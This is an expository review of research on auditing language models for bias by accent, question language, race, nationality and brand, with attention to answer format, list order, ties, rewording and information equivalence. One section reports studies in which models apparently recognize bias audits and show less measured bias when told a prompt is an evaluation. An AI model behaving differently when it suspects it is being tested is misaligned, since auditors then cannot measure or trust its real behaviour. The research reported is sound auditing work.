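A model that accepts speech can pick up cues about a person's origin that a transcript would remove. *VIBE* (2026) uses real recordings to measure how these models' answers vary with the speaker's accent. In its main accent test, every speaker reads the same paragraph, so the words stay fixed while the voice changes. A further test uses a second collection of recordings, with different first languages and more varied sentences.

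In both collections, accent affected the models most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed candidates. In the second collection, the average bias scores were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate review. The models most sensitive to accent in one collection also tended to be the most sensitive in the other (rank correlation 0.76). Testing only hiring could therefore have made a model seem to largely ignore accents, even though its advice varied with them much more.

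Recordings of real people are harder to match than text. Two speakers with different accents also differ in pitch, pace and age, and perhaps in microphone quality. The second collection has only 24 speakers across all its language groups, so one unusual voice could noticeably shift a group's average. Synthetic voices can reduce the problem by giving one voice several accents, though the synthesis may introduce oddities of its own. An accent is also only a rough guide to nationality, because it reflects where and how someone learned a language. Many citizens speak their country's main language with a foreign accent.

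### The language of the question

The most common nationality cue in ordinary use may be the language people write in. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants from different countries. Russians, for example, often credit the radio to Alexander Popov and Italians to Guglielmo Marconi. The researchers wrote 1,380 prompts in twelve languages, some open ("Who invented X?") and some naming two candidates. They sent each prompt to each model five times and recorded which claimants appeared in the nearly 76,000 answers.

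Popov appeared in 85 percent of answers to questions in Russian and 48 percent of answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared in 98 percent of answers in Chinese and 79 percent in other languages. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared in 81 percent of answers in Portuguese and 66 percent in other languages. The Wright brothers and Newton appeared in at least 98 percent of answers whether or not the question was in English.

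Across all claimants, asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 (95 percent interval 1.33 to 2.43, clustered by dispute). An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a probability of 50 percent to 64 percent, but one of 98 percent only to 99. This partly explains why the results for the famous English-speaking figures were stable, although the odds ratio was also smaller for dominant claimants. In open questions, which offered no names, the odds ratio was 3.01.

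These differences are in which inventors the answers mention, since fewer than 1 percent of the answers about radio presented a single inventor as settled fact. Almost every answer mentioned Marconi. Answers to questions asked in Russian usually mentioned Popov too, while answers in other languages did so about half the time.

Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because they associated all its main claimants with English. As expected, language made little or no difference in that case. They also considered whether the models that coded the answers might have recognized a name more easily in its native script. When they restricted the analysis to claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, the odds ratio fell to 1.49 but remained clearly above 1.

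Wang and Suresh found a similar pattern in law. Their prompts were short phrases in English or Chinese, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", that named no country. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. When the instructions asked for a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3 percent of those in Chinese assumed Chinese rules. All seven models shifted in the same direction. Without that instruction, many answers compared several countries or stayed general.

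Wang and Suresh are concerned about users whose language does not match their location. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may get an accurate account of the rules in China, which is no use to them.

### Why a translation is not a matched pair

When an auditor changes "a person from France" to "a person from China", the rest of the prompt stays the same, whereas translating a prompt changes every word. A bilingual researcher checked that Wang and Suresh's paired prompts had the same meaning, but phrases with the same meaning can still have different associations. For example, one may be the everyday term and the other the title of a particular country's law.

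The writing system can also suggest a country. Wang and Suresh's sample prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Traditional characters might have led to different assumptions about the country, even in the same language.

In the study by Guey and colleagues, the models also replied in the language of the question 99.2 percent of the time. The Russian question may help the model recall Popov, or the model may mention Popov because it is writing for Russian readers. Guey and colleagues propose varying the language of the question while requiring every answer in the same language, which would distinguish these explanations. If Popov still appeared more often after Russian questions, the language of the answer could not be the reason.

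Finally, the provider of a commercial model may treat languages differently, for instance by adding hidden instructions about local conditions or safety. Wang and Suresh therefore describe their result as an association that users encounter, and do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. This uncertainty hardly affects their practical warning, because the user gets the wrong country's rules whatever the cause, but it makes the result much harder to attribute to a model's view of China.

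An auditor can test whether a model uses language to guess the user's location by stating the location in both the English and Chinese prompts. If a model told that the user lives in Canada gives Canadian rules in both languages, it was probably guessing the location from the language when the prompt didn't state it. If it still favors Chinese law when asked in Chinese, there is another cause, such as a lack of Chinese text about Canadian law.

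### Where the results conflict

A cue that points to China lowers DeepSeek's agreement with a text but makes its answers more likely to assume Chinese law. In Wang and Suresh's audit, DeepSeek assumed Chinese law in 48 percent of its answers to Chinese prompts and 7 percent of its answers to English ones. The two effects are compatible because agreeing with a text and choosing a legal system are different outcomes. Both might occur because a cue makes the model adopt the viewpoint it associates with a country. The model would then apply Chinese law to a question in Chinese and judge a Chinese author's statement by the Chinese government's position.

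That explanation does not cover everything Germani and Spitale found. All four models also gave Chinese authors lower ratings on COVID-19 policies and public health, where it is less clear that the statements conflicted with the Chinese government's views. The models may also rate Chinese authors lower in general, apart from the effect of expectations, but the study does not measure by how much.

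The evidence on whether models favour their developers' countries is more consistent, and mostly suggests that they don't. DeepSeek was the harshest of the four models toward Chinese authors. When Wang and Suresh required a single answer in English, the Chinese models assumed American rules 81 percent of the time and the American models 70 percent. In Chinese, the American models assumed Chinese rules 59 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the Chinese models. With only seven models, these differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea of home preference.

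The brand audits were less clear on this point. The study of inventions cannot settle it because only one of its disputes had a main claimant from China.

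## How far do wording, answer format and order decide the result?

When an audit makes a model choose between two identical items, list order or a trivial difference in wording can decide nearly every case. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that models favour a group when they rate people and penalize it when they rank them. Both would be instrument effects, which are changes in the measured result caused by how the question is presented.

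### Do ratings and rankings point in opposite directions?

Audits of the same models have found bias both for and against minorities. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) argued that answer format explains much of this disagreement. Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave the claimants names that signalled one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals for priority from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

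In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in one list out of fifteen. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions below white claimants, with an interval that just included zero, and Black claimants showed no detectable gap. Only the Asian result is a statistically clear reversal, and the gaps in both formats are very small.

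Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the pattern extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They put twelve invented applications in each field under the forty names Lukk had used, and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications of unequal quality.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The main comparison tested whether the hiring gap between Black and white applicants changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. As Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, that interval does not rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's, so their case depends on the equivalence tests.

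### What the null result excludes

The margins for those tests come from Lukk's results. The table compares Black and white names in hiring, and positive numbers indicate a preference for Black applicants.

| Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Largest gap the data allow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking, in positions | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.174 | 0.067 |
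| Ranking with extra data | 0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The rating result rules out an advantage as large as Lukk's, but a smaller one remains plausible. The estimate was positive in four of the five models. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The corresponding p-value is between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing for a single test but is above the 0.0014 threshold for the smallest of 36 p-values.

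The audit ruled out a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for Black applicants in hiring only after the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications. They disclose that they did this after seeing the first estimate. However, 0.067 was Lukk's figure for Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants either. The most precise ranking estimate therefore doesn't directly test the one clear reversal. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of the published size in either setting.

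The planted disparities support the same reading. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.25 at 0.19, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.25. It could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, which are close to the sizes in dispute.

Vohra and Ravikiran also let the models declare ties, so their null result does not apply to audits that require a strict order. When they ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models, both effects were in the published direction, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may be real for charity appeals, perhaps because of something about those appeals, but there is no good evidence yet that it is a general property of ratings and rankings.

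Both audits used names that signal race and gender. We can't infer from them how large a gap to expect for brands or countries, because developers may have trained models specifically to treat races and genders alike. But researchers have found the same problems with ties, order and wording in tests with products and countries.

### Why forced choice exaggerates small differences

Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the copies differed in the race associated with the name, in a hobby or in a neighbourhood. The hobby was a placebo attribute, a detail that should not matter and so shows what the audit reports when no gap is expected.

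The hobby result weakens Lukk's conclusion that equal splitting was specific to protected attributes. Lukk's models nearly always split the money equally when appeals differed only in race or gender, but rarely when they differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of hardship is relevant to a decision about aid, whereas a hobby is irrelevant to most jobs. The models may treat options equally whenever they differ only in something irrelevant to the decision.

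Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how forbidding ties affects an audit. They wrote résumés that were identical except for a final section on community activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs. When the prompt ruled out ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. A comparison with the Anglo résumés gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the usual warning level of 0.80. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94 percent of the pairs and the disparity disappeared.

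In forced choices, the models also favored résumés with extra text. Chen and Xiao paired résumés that had the final section with versions that lacked it. The version with the section won 64.8 percent of the time when the section suggested no particular background, and between 58.8 and 63.4 percent when it suggested one. When the models scored résumés one at a time, minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

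A simple model of choice shows how a weak influence can decide every case. Suppose that the choice between products $A$ and $B$ depends on the difference between their scores,

$$d = (q_A - q_B) + b \pm c$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ reflect the quality of the products, $b$ is a slight pull towards $A$'s brand, and $c$ is the advantage of being listed first. The sign of $c$ is positive when $A$ comes first and negative when it comes second. With only two options, the temperature formula reduces to

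$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

If the products are identical, quality cancels and only $b$ and $c$ remain. At a temperature of zero, the model picks $A$ whenever $d$ is positive, however small it is. With $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0.01$, it picks $A$ in both orders, so $A$'s brand wins every trial. If $c$ is 0.03 instead, it picks whichever product comes first, so each brand wins half the trials in a balanced audit. A quality difference of 0.1 would outweigh both influences. A weak preference could therefore produce a unanimous result like the one in Chu and Hou's 670 trials.

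At a temperature of 1, the same brand would win only 50.5 percent of the time. But trivial details can produce nearly unanimous choices at ordinary temperatures too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.7, choose between headphones with the same price, rating and specifications. When they added "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" to one description, GPT-4o chose that product in nearly every trial. A claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers had the same effect.

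The researchers then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. This took an increase of about 2 percent for the serial number and 13 percent for the best-seller claim, although the two sentences had looked equally powerful in the forced choice at equal prices.

The serial-number result also matters for brand audits that give each product its own description, because a wording difference that looks harmless to the auditor could decide a forced choice.

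Forced choices can't reveal how often a model would have tied. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this with a short argument. Let $q$ be the share of forced choices that go to $A$. For any share of ties $u$ below 1, the probabilities

$$\pi_{\text{tie}} = u, \qquad \pi_A = (1-u)\,q, \qquad \pi_B = (1-u)(1-q)$$

give the same forced-choice results. If $A$ wins 60 percent of the time, the model might prefer $A$ in 60 percent of cases and $B$ in the other 40. It might also be indifferent in 90 percent of cases, prefer $A$ in 6 and prefer $B$ in 4. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

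Answer format has also affected the results of research on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They asked the model to compare lives saved in every pairing of eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

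This shows that the ranking of countries depended on the scale, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. "No preference" is an obviously safe answer to a question about the value of human lives, and a model could give it and still treat countries differently in other tasks.

Ties can also hide differences a model can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored competing responses to a prompt separately and gave identical scores to 67 percent of pairs. When it compared the responses directly, it nearly always picked one, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Its choices recovered information about quality that the separate scores had lost.

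Models also differ in how often they choose a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave several models the same comparisons of non-identical summaries with an "Equal" option. DeepSeek V3.1 never used it, while GPT-5-mini used it 17 percent of the time. If one model ties two brands less often than another does, it may just choose ties less often in general.

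### List order

The order of the options can matter as much as the attribute under test. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a mortgage or a promotion. Each pair of files appeared twice, the second time with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time and the first-listed candidate 57.2 percent of the time.

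In Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, being listed first raised a disguised application by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest gap for any race or gender was 0.049. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the order effect is comparable to the demographic gaps and not clearly larger.

Order effects are also large for products. In Chu and Hou's experiments, list position explained 6.5 percent of the variation in rankings, over five times as much as brand did. When Allouah and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a text list of eight products, it selected a product 4.1 percent of the time when that product was last and about seven times as often when it was first.

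An auditor can't correct for order with a figure from another study, because the effect changes with the task. The models Rozado tested showed little or no order effect when the outcome was bad for the person chosen, such as a layoff. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, chose the first product in 60.1 percent of Buecheler and colleagues' main trials. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), it favoured the second-listed statement in one political science study and had almost no order preference in another.

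Asking about each pair in both orders separates the two influences. Zhang and colleagues show that if position adds a constant amount to the log odds, then

$$\text{preference} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

where $\ell_1$ is the log odds of choosing $A$ when it comes first and $\ell_2$ the log odds when it comes second. Suppose a model chooses $A$ 80 percent of the time in first place and 60 percent in second place. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the preference is 0.90, which corresponds to choosing $A$ 71 percent of the time. An auditor who always listed $A$ first would have reported 80 percent.

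Balancing the order of the products removes order bias from the average, but a strong order effect can still hide a preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in about 97 percent of Buecheler and colleagues' trials. In a balanced audit of such a model, each product wins about half the time, whether or not the model would prefer one of them without the order effect.

### Rewording the question

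Studies of product recommendations disagree about how much wording matters. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the brands that OpenAI and Anthropic models recommended for questions such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (a CRM is software for managing customer relationships). It measured overlap as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Repeating a question word for word gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, while rewording it gave 0.29. If each list has five brands, the lists share three or four after an exact repeat and a little over two after a rewording.

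Jack and colleagues also found an overlap of 0.33 between the recommendations of the two companies' models when asked the same question, so rewording the question changed the recommendations about as much as switching providers did. More reasoning effort made little difference. The models searched the web before answering, and rewording a question can bring up different pages.

The repeated questions and the reworded questions came from different sets, so some of the difference in overlap may be due to the questions themselves. Jack and colleagues work for Unusual, which has a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers.

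*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that brand lists were generally robust to rewording, with overlaps for GPT often above 0.6. The two studies asked different systems different questions, so both results may be correct. Where rewording does change the lists, it has helped some brands more than others. The template term in the variance formula describes this variation in the gap.

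Part of what looks like an effect of wording is ordinary sampling noise. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of the combinations of model and stereotype. But asking more questions gives the answer more chances to change, so it is fairer to compare three wordings with three identical calls. The answer changed in 10.5 percent of cases across the three wordings and in 6.3 percent across the identical calls. The difference was about 4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.5.

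Changing the kind of test altered the comparison between models more than rewording did. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 stereotypes into four kinds of test and ranked the models by how often they gave the stereotyped answer. For 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the order reversed in at least one test. The choice alone was also an unreliable measure of whether a response supported the stereotype. In 31 percent of responses that had to include both a choice and an explanation, the model chose the stereotyped option but its explanation did not support the stereotype.

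They then calculated how well 200 responses per model could estimate the average over 360 templates. The estimate was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when all 200 responses came from one template, and by 1.9 when they were spread at random over the templates. These errors are for the overall rate of stereotyped answers, and the error in a gap between two brands could be larger or smaller.

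Rewording the product information can also change how models rank products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 persuasive techniques from advertising and communication research that changed the product text but not the specifications. One technique put the target product first in 76 percent of cases.

### An apparent race gap of −0.32

A badly balanced test of wording can create a gap on its own. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating question for a subset of the hiring applications, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.42 points (0.32 standard deviations) relative to those of white applicants. But the schedule for assigning names had given the two groups different applications in this subset, whereas in the main experiment every application had appeared under every name.

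The cause was a common factor in the schedule. Suppose an auditor assigns forty names to twelve applications in rotation. Both numbers are divisible by four, so the first application only receives names 1, 5, 9 and so on. If the races also repeat every four names, that application always gets names of the same race.

The apparent gap reflected differences in the strength of the applications. Under the original wording, applications in the subset with Black names had averaged 2.96 points, and those with white names had averaged 3.39. The gap shrank to −0.01 when the researchers compared the groups on shared applications. They also reran the test with each race appearing equally often on every application and found gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 under the two new wordings. A brand audit could produce a similar false gap if it tested one brand mostly on the better product descriptions.

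### Does the model recognize the audit?

Four copies of one application under different names look like a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier prompts in a new session and asked what each request was for. They asked this both as a multiple-choice question, with a fairness test among the options, and as an open question.

| Applications in the list | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
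|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Unequal quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Unequal quality, names of one race | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstated how often models recognized the disguised audit. Models chose the fairness option just as often for lists with no racial contrast, so they were probably responding to the option itself. The open question may understate recognition, since a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Both questions came after the decision, so the answers don't prove that the model had recognized the test when it ranked the applications.

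Ties between identical applications are hard to interpret when models recognize the test. The models may have tied them because the content was the same, or because they had learned to treat people equally in anything that looks like a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate these explanations because every kind of list with identical content was both tied and widely recognized as a test.

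Lukk's results suggest that tests may hide bias when their purpose is obvious. When the appeals differed only in race, the median model split the money equally every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, equal splits fell to 2 percent and the gap rose to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences added up instead of cancelling. Chance can also produce much larger gaps when the amounts vary with the claimants' situations.

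*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, reports a more direct experiment. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the tested models' measured bias. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. The note may also have worked as a hint to be careful, which is different from a model working out for itself that it is being audited.

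A shopping list in which ten products share the same price, rating and number of reviews may look just as artificial as four identical résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran asked only about job, loan and medical applications, so their recognition rates may not hold for brand audits.

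## When a brand or country is swapped, what else changes?

Replacing "from France" with "from China" in a prompt may also change what a model assumes about a product's price, quality and safety, or about a person's class, religion and legal status. The measured gap combines the effects of these assumptions, so it may differ from the effect of the nationality or brand itself.

### Information equivalence

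Political scientists have the same problem when they experiment on people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined surveys that describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail and compare the answers. They call the versions information equivalent if the detail changes beliefs about the attribute under test and about nothing else that could affect the answer. Let $Z$ be the version a respondent reads, 1 or 0, and let $B_i(Z)$ be what respondent $i$ then believes about the background. The condition is

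$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0)\quad\text{for every respondent } i$$

As with the names on résumés, random assignment doesn't ensure this. If the condition fails, the measured effect may differ from the attribute's effect in size and even in direction.

Dafoe and colleagues tested information equivalence by repeating a well-known experiment with 3,080 Americans. Respondents read that a country would soon have a nuclear bomb and that it was, or was not, a democracy, and then said whether they would support attacking it. They also answered placebo questions about ten background features, such as the country's region, religion and wealth. These questions asked about the country ten years earlier, so that the answers would not reflect democracy's consequences. If information equivalence held, the two groups should have answered alike, but their answers differed significantly on all ten features. Those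 told the country was a democracy were more likely to imagine it as rich, Christian, mostly white and allied with the United States.

Democracies do tend to have these features, so the researchers could predict the differences in advance. An auditor can do the same for a brand or country by listing what usually goes with it. The experiment was on people, but a model trained on human writing could easily have learned the same associations.

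Such inferences don't always overturn a result. In the version of the experiment that best prevented them, people were still less willing to attack a democracy, and by a slightly larger margin.

### Can an audit isolate race?

A country could change its government and keep its location, but it is much less clear what it would mean to change only a person's race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race consists of many elements, such as skin colour, language, neighbourhood and social class. Researchers can't assign the whole bundle at random, but they can measure the response to one racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. An audit that varies names takes the first approach, which Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, call a partial solution. Cues also vary in strength. By their figures, about 90 percent of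 people with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75 percent of those named Jefferson.

A US court decision quoted by Phenomenal World (2019) says the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong test because there is no effect of "race alone" to find. Race is a system of social meanings that changes how people interpret everything else about a person.

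If a Black applicant and a white applicant list the same high school diploma, an employer who knows that the state neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods may value it less on the Black applicant's résumé. The researcher could specify a mostly white school, an integrated school or a test score instead, but each could also mean something different for the two applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment fits this argument, since better credentials helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

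Kohler-Hausmann nevertheless accepts audits as evidence of discrimination. On this account, audits persuade people who share the moral judgement that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response. People don't always make that judgement when the inputs are identical. If a man and a woman apply for jobs in identical skirts and the man gets fewer offers, people may disagree about whether this is sex discrimination.

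The best reply is that an audit doesn't have to isolate race, because the decision-maker is responsible for how they respond to the signal. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already shifted the question from a person's actual race to how others perceive it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops the reply using Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Wearing a cape doesn't make someone a Royal, but an experimenter can test whether people treat Royals differently by putting a cape on a commoner and seeing whether others step aside, and this is a good test.

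A name on a résumé works in the same way, because it normally indicates race. An employer who calls Greg but not Jamal is still responsible even if they used race only to guess at schooling, because the applicant's race still made the difference. Weinberger also points out that the law needs a test like this to distinguish racial discrimination from an employer's dislike of one individual.

Weinberger concedes that the reply cannot separate race from class, so if a name suggests class directly, the more cautious reading by Haim and colleagues still applies. The reply also works best when only a few signals carry the information. When actors restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with the candidates' genders swapped, many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a man's smile differently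 from a woman's, so it's hard to say which gestures the actors should have kept. A written prompt usually has fewer such signals, which makes it more like the résumé than the debate.

### What a model may know about a brand

The reply works for race because employers should not hold race against an applicant, even as a clue to something else. But shoppers are free to use brands as clues, which is much of what brands are for. Weinberger makes a similar point about art buyers, who pay more for authentic paintings and care about the signs of authenticity because those signs are normally reliable. Shoppers can likewise use a brand name to tell who made a product and who will honour the warranty. In a matched pair, the auditor changes the name without changing the product, and the model cannot detect this.

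Suppose an audit describes a phone charger with a fixed price, power and rating. A model recommends it 70 percent of the time under an established brand name and 50 percent under an obscure one. The description doesn't include the charger's failure rate. If the model has learned that the established brand's chargers fail less often, the 20-point gap may reflect good advice. A list of specifications leaves out a lot about most products, though this is less of a problem for drugs with the same active ingredient, which are close to interchangeable.

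The auditor can look for such inferences with placebo questions. In separate sessions, the auditor asks what failure rate the model expects, and the answers are 2 percent for the established brand and 5 percent for the obscure one. The auditor then adds randomly chosen failure rates to the description and finds that each extra point lowers the recommendation rate by 4 points. Expected failures would account for 12 of the 20 points, which leaves

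$$20 - 4 \times (5 - 2) = 8 \text{ points}$$

The remaining 8 points could come from the name itself or from beliefs about something else, such as customer service. The calculation also assumes that the failure rates the model gives when asked are the ones that influence its recommendations. Dafoe and colleagues warn that dividing up an effect this way usually requires assumptions that are at least as strong as those behind information equivalence and harder to check.

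If the two brands' chargers really do fail at rates of 2 and 5 percent, the model is right to take the difference into account, but if they fail equally often, its preference is based on an error. The audit would show the same 12-point gap in either case, so the auditor needs data on actual failures to tell whether the gap is justified.

### Removing the extra information

Auditors can try to stop a brand name from carrying extra information, but every method introduces a problem of its own.

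Comparing two invented names removes the effect of what the model has learned about real companies. But most brand audits are about real brands, and an auditor can't learn how a model treats Nike or Samsung from a gap between two invented names. Invented names can still suggest a country or a price range, so the auditor should use many of them and assign them at random. Comparing an invented name with a real one, as Chu and Hou did, reintroduces the difference in familiarity. Invented brands may also strengthen the effect of other cues. Dafoe and colleagues expect larger violations of information equivalence when readers know little about the thing described, because they infer more from the cue. "Made in China" may therefore affect a model's opinion of an unknown laptop more than its opinion of a MacBook.

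Adding detail to a prompt leaves the model less to infer. In one version of the nuclear experiment, the researchers added details about the country's military power, trade and alliances. Beliefs about trade, alliances and closely related features such as joint military exercises became more similar, although some difference nearly always remained. Beliefs about region, religion and wealth still differed widely.

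Extra details can make the problem worse. If the description had placed the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" would have become a stronger clue to its religion, because the two are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Giving both products the same price could have a similar effect in a brand audit. If a watch is priced at $60, changing its brand from an unknown company to Rolex also changes it from an ordinary watch to a probable fake.

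Masking replaces the name with something like "Brand A". Comparing a real name with the masked version shows whether the name helps or hurts the product, whereas comparing two real names shows only the difference between them. But a slogan or model number may still reveal the brand, just as the redacted files in the study by Gaebler and colleagues still contained clues to race and gender. The masked version also may not be a neutral baseline, because models can make assumptions about missing information. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three models were asked to guess the race of users who had given no demographic cue, two of them guessed "white" nearly every time. A model might similarly assume that a product without a brand name is a cheap generic one.

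The auditor can also state strong evidence of quality, such as the same independent test result for both products. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving such information in some versions and withholding it in others. If the gap is 20 points without the test result and 5 points with it, beliefs about quality probably produced most of the gap. The remaining 5 points estimate the effect of the name when both products have the same test result.

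That interpretation holds only if the model gives the test equal weight under both names, and the same problem arose with the diploma. The evidence may also be so favourable that the model recommends the product nearly every time under either name, leaving little room for the two rates to differ.

Dafoe and colleagues tried this remedy in an experiment about welfare applicants named Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker made respondents' beliefs about the two women more similar on matters such as work experience and criminal convictions. But their beliefs about the two still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

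The researchers had more success when they described the attribute as the result of an accident. In this version of the nuclear experiment, an army officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survived and the democracy continued, or the president died and the army took over. Whether the shot was fatal reveals little about a country's religion or oil reserves, and background beliefs differed much less between the two outcomes. A brand audit could similarly describe a factory that makes one kettle for two companies and chooses the label for each unit at random. If a model's choice reflected this story, assumed differences in build quality would not affect it, but assumed differences in the companies' repair services still could.

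Results from such a story apply only to products like the one it describes, and the story may not stop other assumptions from changing. In an experiment on subsidized childcare, researchers told participants that a lottery had allocated the places. Participants who were told they had won still imagined a different sort of company from those who were told they had lost, perhaps because winning suggested that there were plenty of places.

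### When the right answer depends on the country

Nationality resembles race in some questions and brands in others. A model has no good reason to rate an essay on media freedom lower because its author is Chinese, but it must consider nationality when someone asks about a visa. Suppose an American engineer and a French engineer living in Paris ask where they have to file tax returns. Identical answers would mislead one of them, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the American will generally have to file there as well as in France. Product advice can also depend on the user's country, because a kettle built for American voltage is no use in Germany. "Difference awareness" is the ability to treat groups differently when the facts require it.

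When the correct answer depends on the user's country, the auditor should compare accuracy between countries instead of comparing the answers. A model that gives everyone the American rule shows no difference in its answers, but it is wrong for users whose countries have a different rule. The auditor therefore needs a set of correct answers for each country and has to update it as laws change.

An auditor who uses equal treatment as the standard has to choose questions for which the attribute is irrelevant. Tonneau and colleagues did this for race and gender. They chose medical questions whose answers don't depend on either, and they specified the job, city, education and experience in their salary questions.

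The same salary questions would not be suitable for testing nationality preferences. "From India" may suggest that an applicant needs a work permit, which could change what opening salary request is reasonable. The auditor could add that both applicants are citizens of the country where the job is, but "from India" would then describe a person's background rather than their nationality.

Nationality cues also overlap with race and religion, as Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge. Their benchmark has a question about organized crime that involves an Italian and an African, who differ in more than nationality, and "African" isn't a nationality. A country can also suggest a political position, as it did when DeepSeek rejected a Chinese author's argument for Taiwanese independence.

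### Different cues for the same group

If cues conveyed only group membership, any clear cue for a group should produce the same result. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts, based on 501 requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They used a first name, an explicit label or a previous conversation by someone from the group to signal that the user was Black or white. They also used dialect as a cue, translating the requests into African American English for the Black version and keeping the standard English originals for the white version. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

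The researchers measured how far a cue shifted the answer to each prompt, compared with the answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts across prompts. The correlation averaged 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different races, but was only 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same race. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled did.

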